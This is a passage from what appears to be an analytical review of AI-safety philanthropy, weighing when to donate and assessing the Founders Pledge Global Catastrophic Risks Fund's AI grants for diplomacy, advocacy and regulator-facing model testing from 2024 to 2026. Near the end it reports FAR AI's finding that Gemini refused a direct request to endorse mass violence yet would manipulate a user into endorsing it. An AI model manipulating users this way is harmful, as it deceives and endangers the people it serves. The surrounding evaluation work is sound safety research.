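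Short timelines weaken the case for waiting. At a return of 5% a year above inflation, $1 million becomes about $1.63 million in ten years. If the opportunities are just as good then, the donor can do 63% more good by waiting. But suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI will have arrived by then and the money will be useless. The expected value of waiting falls to about $815,000, so giving now is better. On these assumptions, giving now is better whenever the chance of being too late is above 39%. Dickens writes that forecasts suggest a 25% to 75% chance of transformative AI within five to ten years, and most of that range is above 39%.

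Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson dispute the assumption that the money becomes useless. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast about early-stage research, they argue that donors should spend most philanthropic money *during* the intelligence explosion, a period when AI would rapidly accelerate its own development. They think investments could plausibly grow tenfold to a hundredfold, and that charities could use AI workers instead of struggling to hire people. With tenfold growth, waiting would be better in the example above unless the chance of being too late exceeded 90%.

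They also discuss reasons to doubt the case for waiting. New money may crowd out old, and donors' values may drift while they wait. MacAskill worries that philanthropists may have to learn by trying one thing after another in the real world, which AI labour could not speed up. Both think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

MacAskill's worry applies strongly to most of what Barnes recommends. Officials cannot rehearse a shutdown plan after the emergency has begun, and a young lawyer needs years to reach an influential post. Research that AI workers might soon do cheaply is easier to postpone, so a very large donor could sensibly save some money for it, but should fund plans, institutions and training now.

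The published summary of Barnes's Future of Life Institute interview does not include his conclusion on patient philanthropy, but the forecast in his guide suggests that donors should give soon.

### The case for more advocacy

Barnes's four areas don't include advocacy, which Dickens thinks needs money more than research does. He argues that neither technical nor policy research reduces risk until a government or company adopts the results. By quick estimates, this last step gets less than 10% as much funding as research. He also cites Jason Green-Lowe's estimate, from LinkedIn data, that there are three times as many AI governance researchers as advocates.

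Ideally, Dickens would have the field spend 10 to 20 years on research, form a consensus and then campaign for it, but he expects that to be too slow. Two of his four top project ideas are talking to policymakers about existential risk from AI and writing legislation to reduce it. The other two concern animal welfare, which he thinks AI could greatly affect. None of Barnes's four areas covers animal welfare.

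Barnes's and Dickens's recommendations overlap more than their headings suggest. LawAI's advice on drafting is close to the legislative work Dickens wants, though he would presumably value its research papers less. Dickens also wants rules that would halt frontier development when a particular warning sign appears, and the means to enforce them. These are contingency plans and shutdown mechanisms for a whole industry. The two disagree most clearly about technical research, which Dickens thinks is much better funded than policy work and already well served by other grantmakers.

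Dickens's evidence on that point is thin. He set technical research aside early, partly because other people knew more about it, and did not seriously try to measure how much money it received. He spent three months on the review and has no background in policy. Coefficient Giving, which has far more experience of technical grants, concluded in 2025 that it had been too slow to expand them. Dickens is more convincing about the shortage of advocates, but one cannot infer the right ratio of researchers to advocates from the fact that there are three researchers for every advocate.

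Advocacy can also backfire. Dickens accepts that talking about AI's importance has encouraged people to build it, and he thinks campaigners should stress the danger instead. Some people he respects believe that advocacy does harm by default. He disagrees, partly because his own research found that peaceful protests increased public support, from which he infers that milder forms of persuasion are unlikely to do worse. But evidence from protests is a poor guide to the effects of private meetings with officials. An official who learns that AI could decide the balance of power may conclude that their country should build it first. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and LawAI also run that risk whenever they brief a government, so Barnes's preference for expert advice does not avoid it.

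## What the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund has paid for in AI

From 2024 to mid-2026, the GCR Fund and the donors working alongside it put about $2.6 million into AI projects. In 2025 most of this money went to unofficial diplomacy. In the first half of 2026 most of it went to tests of AI models that regulators could use.

### How the fund works and who ran it

Founders Pledge announced the fund on the Effective Altruism Forum, saying it would cover war, pandemics and AI, with special emphasis on relations between great powers. A war between the United States and China would be a catastrophe in itself, and hostility between them also makes other dangers harder to manage. The programme that runs the fund still considers cooperation between great powers necessary for getting through the arrival of transformative technology safely.

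Founders Pledge says that it finds gaps, builds projects and moves faster than the largest funders can. Building projects is the most unusual of these. When staff see a need for a project that nobody is running, they look for a team, help design the work and provide the first funding. In 2024, current and former policymakers told staff that nobody had an overview of the unofficial talks between great powers, so some talks duplicated each other while other topics were not discussed at all. According to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks*, the staff then designed a twice-yearly forum with the US National Academy of Sciences, which led to a grant of $429,000. Other funders have since joined, which is a good sign because they can judge the project more impartially than staff who helped create it.

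Christian Ruhl managed the fund in its early years, according to Giving What We Can's *Election Candidate*, and remained co-lead through 2025 and part of 2026. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* names Libbie Prescott as the programme's lead in 2025. Sammy Martin, who joined that year, wrote the account of the 2026 AI grants.

Barnes's part was small, as far as the public sources show. The launch announcement mentions him once, as co-author of a planned post on when to give and how the GCR Fund and the Patient Philanthropy Fund fit together. Founders Pledge's descriptions of the AI grants do not credit him with any. His colleagues made the grants based on beliefs much like his, but he might have spent the money differently.

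### Diplomacy and research, 2023 to 2025

The fund took in $534,688 and granted $322,170 in 2023, its first year, according to Founders Pledge's *Global catastrophic risks*. Its staff also advised outside donors on $5.51 million of grants that year, about 17 times what the fund gave, so the fund's spending alone understates their influence.

One early grant went to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a bipartisan think tank in Washington. CNAS spent a year studying a possible International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, which would set guidelines for countries that deploy autonomous weapons. Such an agreement might cover what two navies should do when an unmanned vessel behaves unexpectedly near the other side's ships. Founders Pledge hoped the agreement would also be a starting point for later negotiations about more powerful AI.

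In December 2024, Founders Pledge began developing a project with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on AI competition between the United States and China. The fund and a group of donors together provided $300,000, but Founders Pledge does not say how much each gave. Carnegie was to advise AI companies and officials, hold Track 2 dialogues, and include safety measures in any large partnership between the government and the companies. A report to Congress had just recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. Safety rules would be easier to include at the start of such a program than to add later.

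The fund also gave CNAS $156,770 to study how the US government could detect and respond to dangerous AI. Founders Pledge's *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response* lists ideas that CNAS would explore, including stronger protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, a safety review board, and crisis plans adapted to AI incidents.

In 2025 the fund granted $1.68 million to ten projects, according to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*. Seven of them, which received about $990,000 in total, dealt mainly or partly with AI. This count leaves out a $400,000 project on how to end a nuclear war, although part of that research concerns AI agents.

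Four of the seven grants, worth $640,000, paid for dialogues:

- **CNAS** received $250,000 to bring together experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The three Asian economies make much of the equipment and many of the chips that advanced AI needs, but they had no standing forum on its risks.
- **INHR**, which runs talks between American and Chinese experts, received $200,000 for discussions of AI agents, artificial general intelligence and the use of AI in biology. The fund had supported its work before, including a session for policymakers at a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*.
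- **The Institute for Security and Technology** received $140,000 to plan American-Chinese talks on superintelligence in a form that would appeal to the Trump administration.
- **The Hoover and Brookings institutions** received $50,000 to brief officials on what they had learned from their existing talks with Chinese experts.

The fund gave the Institute for Progress $150,000 to increase the US government's expertise in the overlap between AI and biosecurity. The Arms Control Negotiation Academy received $100,000 to teach arms control specialists about advanced AI, since most of them know little about its recent progress. The Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI, received $100,000 to fund about 14 stories and pay one reporter's salary for a year.

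The fund also paid for two nuclear dialogues, which brought its spending on talks to about $930,000. Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropy gives such diplomacy only $1 million to $4 million a year. If that is right, the fund supplied between roughly a quarter and nearly all of the money in this field, even though it is tiny by the standards of AI philanthropy.

### Testing AI for regulators, 2026

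Martin's account for Founders Pledge lists five AI grants in the first half of 2026, totaling $1,164,600. Members gave $200,000 of this directly, and the fund provided the rest. About two-thirds of the total went to evaluations, which test what AI models can do and what they will do when asked.

The largest grant, $500,000, went to FAR AI to test whether AI models manipulate people. The EU AI Office was about to gain the power to enforce rules on this risk but lacked the capacity to test for it. Apart Research, which was running a six-month task force for the office, received $200,000 for a team to produce the measurements. Members supplied $100,000 of each grant. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* dates the fund's share of both grants to June 2026, about two months before the powers took effect. That timing supports the fund's claim to move quickly, but it left the researchers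 little time if they were waiting for the money.

Martin argues that manipulation will matter more as people come to rely on AI for decisions, though it may look like a minor danger beside cyberattacks and engineered viruses. Martin also argues that models already often comply when asked to talk a user into a harmful view. Google was the only major AI company whose published safety framework treated persuasion as a capability to track, so a regulator checking the others could not simply borrow their tests.

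The EvalEval Coalition received $63,000 to make AI test results easier to compare. Two laboratories can report different scores for the same model on the same test because one gave it several attempts or extra tools without recording it. The coalition has about 400 members and had already designed a standard format for recording such details. The grant pays for a public website where policymakers can read the results side by side.

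The other two grants concern the politics around testing. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience received $100,000 for polling and press work to defend Britain's AI safety institutions as political support for them weakened. Martin argues that protecting these institutions now costs far less than rebuilding them later. The grant pays for public advocacy, which Dickens thinks donors neglect, whereas Founders Pledge first recommended the centre for its quiet expert advice.

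Future Matters, a nonprofit in Berlin, received $301,600 to coordinate about 130 organisations that work on AI policy and biosecurity. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos, dozens of groups worked out their responses separately. According to Martin, they duplicated work, missed chances to influence decisions and contradicted one another in public. Better communication would help with the first two problems. Contradictions that reflect real disagreement may be worth keeping, because officials should know when experts disagree.

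### How the grants compare with Barnes's guide

Founders Pledge does not sort its grants by the four areas in Barnes's guide, so the division below is a judgement based on what each grant paid for rather than the recipient's usual work. The figures include money that members and other donors gave alongside the fund, but exclude grants without a published amount.

| Area in the guide | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
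|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | $156,770 | none | none |
| Government capacity | none | $150,000 | $863,000 |
| Coordination | $300,000 | $740,000 | $301,600 |
| Technical safety research | none | none | none |
| Outside the four areas (journalism) | none | $100,000 | none |
| **Total** | **$456,770** | **$990,000** | **$1,164,600** |

Some grants could fit in other categories. FAR AI's tests are meant to help a regulator, but they need technical research. Future Matters coordinates campaigners and researchers, whereas Barnes wrote about coordinating major global players. Without the Future Matters grant, the coordination row would show no spending for 2026. The fund may have paid for more dialogues that year through its work on great powers, which Martin's account of the AI grants does not cover.

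Two of the four charities recommended in 2024, FAR AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, received grants in 2026 for work that strengthens or protects government testing. The other two, LawAI and the Effective Institutions Project, do not appear among these grants.

Resilience, the first area on Barnes's list, received about 6% of the money, all of it in the CNAS grant on detection and response. In December 2024, Founders Pledge said it hoped to start more projects of this kind, but the AI grants since then include none. The $400,000 nuclear project shows that the staff still accept the case for resilience, because it involves planning for what happens after deterrence has failed.

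The European deadline is a good explanation for the turn towards testing, because it gave a small grant an unusual chance to matter. The turn may also reflect the staff's backgrounds, since Ruhl researched nuclear war and great powers while Martin's background is in AI. But it took the fund from a field where it is one of the biggest donors into one with much larger funders. FAR AI, for example, planned to spend part of its $30 million from 2025 on a new technical governance team, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. The team would work with policymakers in Britain, America and the EU on standards and ways of checking developers' safety claims.

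The European tests sound close to that work, so FAR AI might have found another way to pay for them. Large donors often restrict their gifts to particular projects, so the $500,000 may have covered something the $30 million could not. Founders Pledge does not say whether it did. The $63,000 that went to EvalEval, a loose coalition without FAR AI's backing, seems more likely to have made a difference.

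### The money the fund held back

The fund took in $8.25 million in 2025 and granted about a fifth as much. On 3 December it had $7.46 million available, enough for more than four years of grants at the 2025 rate. (*Reducing global risks*, the web page covering 2024, gives $5.1 million as the amount contributed to the fund, whereas the 2025 report implies only about $2.7 million by the end of 2024. The later report is itemised and its totals roughly add up, so its figures are the safer ones to use.)

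Founders Pledge says the fund has a balance because much of the money came late in the year, and because the fund has to be able to respond at once to crises that arrive without warning while also paying for slower work. It promised that "the vast majority of the Fund will be deployed in the coming quarters".

The late donations reasonably explain a high balance in December, but the need for a reserve explains much less of it. The fund's own largest contribution to a 2026 AI grant was $400,000, so $2 million would cover five emergencies of that size. Even if the fund had set aside as much as it granted in 2025, about $5.8 million would have remained for projects that were ready to start.

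Progress in 2026 is hard to judge from outside. The five AI grants drew about $965,000 from the fund, or 13% of the December balance. The fund also pays for nuclear and biosecurity work. In September 2026, the latest entry in its public table of direct grants was $295,960 for Future Matters, dated July. This is almost certainly the grant Martin had already described, with the small difference in amount due to exchange rates.

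Barnes says that advanced AI could arrive within a few years, and Martin describes short windows in which a grant can still help. On either view, money does less good if it sits in the fund for a year. Spending it on weak projects would be worse, though, and the most likely bottleneck is staff. Giving to the whole catastrophic-risks programme grew by 277% in 2025, but its publicly listed team had only three people in September 2026. Designing projects from scratch takes far more of their time per dollar than funding established charities.

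Applicants do not seem scarce. In 2025 Founders Pledge and other funders set up a consortium for work on nuclear risk, which received nearly 500 applications in its first round and chose 12. Most of the rejected proposals may have been poor, and AI may be different, but someone has to read the proposals to find out. A donor who wants the fund to move faster might do more good by paying for another grantmaker than by giving it more money to grant.

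### What the grants have achieved

The most concrete result connected with these grants is a change to Google's Gemini. FAR AI tested whether AI models would try to persuade users of harmful views, and found that Gemini would refuse a direct request to endorse mass violence but would manipulate a user into endorsing it. After FAR AI disclosed this, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points, according to Martin.

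The fall is impressive, but Martin does not give the starting rate. A drop from 55% to 4% would nearly solve the problem, but after a drop from 95% to 44% the model would still comply almost half the time. The change also came before the 2026 grant, so it is a good reason to have chosen FAR AI but not evidence of what the $500,000 achieved. The same applies to EvalEval, whose format the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, had already adopted when Martin described the grant.

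The CNAS grant on detection and response very probably led to a substantial study, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025). Egan, Michaels and Withers thank Founders Pledge for making the study possible, and it covers the subjects that the grant was meant to cover. They recommend that Congress protect AI whistleblowers and that the government give CAISI enough money to lead on AI risks. They also want officials to prepare plans for particular emergencies, rehearse them with AI companies, and review what went wrong after any serious incident.

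President Trump's order on testing models for hacking ability came seven months later. Egan and colleagues had urged officials to prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary arrangements proved inadequate, so the order moved policy roughly in the direction they wanted. But nothing connects it to their study, and the hacking skills of the newest models are a more obvious cause. Founders Pledge had promised to track the grant's effects and share them in future updates. Its *2025 Impact Report*, which includes figures from the month after the study came out, does not mention it.

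There is even less evidence about the dialogues. Founders Pledge describes who meets and what they discuss, but its 2025 report doesn't identify any agreement or policy change that came from the AI talks. Some of this is unavoidable, because confidentiality lets people speak freely in such meetings, and an official who later changes position may never explain why. Still, the lack of evidence leaves donors unable to tell whether a dialogue was useful.

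Nearly all of these accounts come from Founders Pledge, which chose the grants and raises money for the fund. Giving What We Can, which helps people choose where to donate, used to recommend the fund because Founders Pledge managed it. It stopped recommending the fund after deciding to rely only on evaluators it had investigated and approved. Giving What We Can has never assessed the grants itself, so this decision was not a judgment on them.

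The European grants should be easier to check than the rest, because the EU AI Office can confirm whether it received the tests and whether it has used them on a model. Martin wrote before the August deadline and so could not say whether the tests arrived in time.
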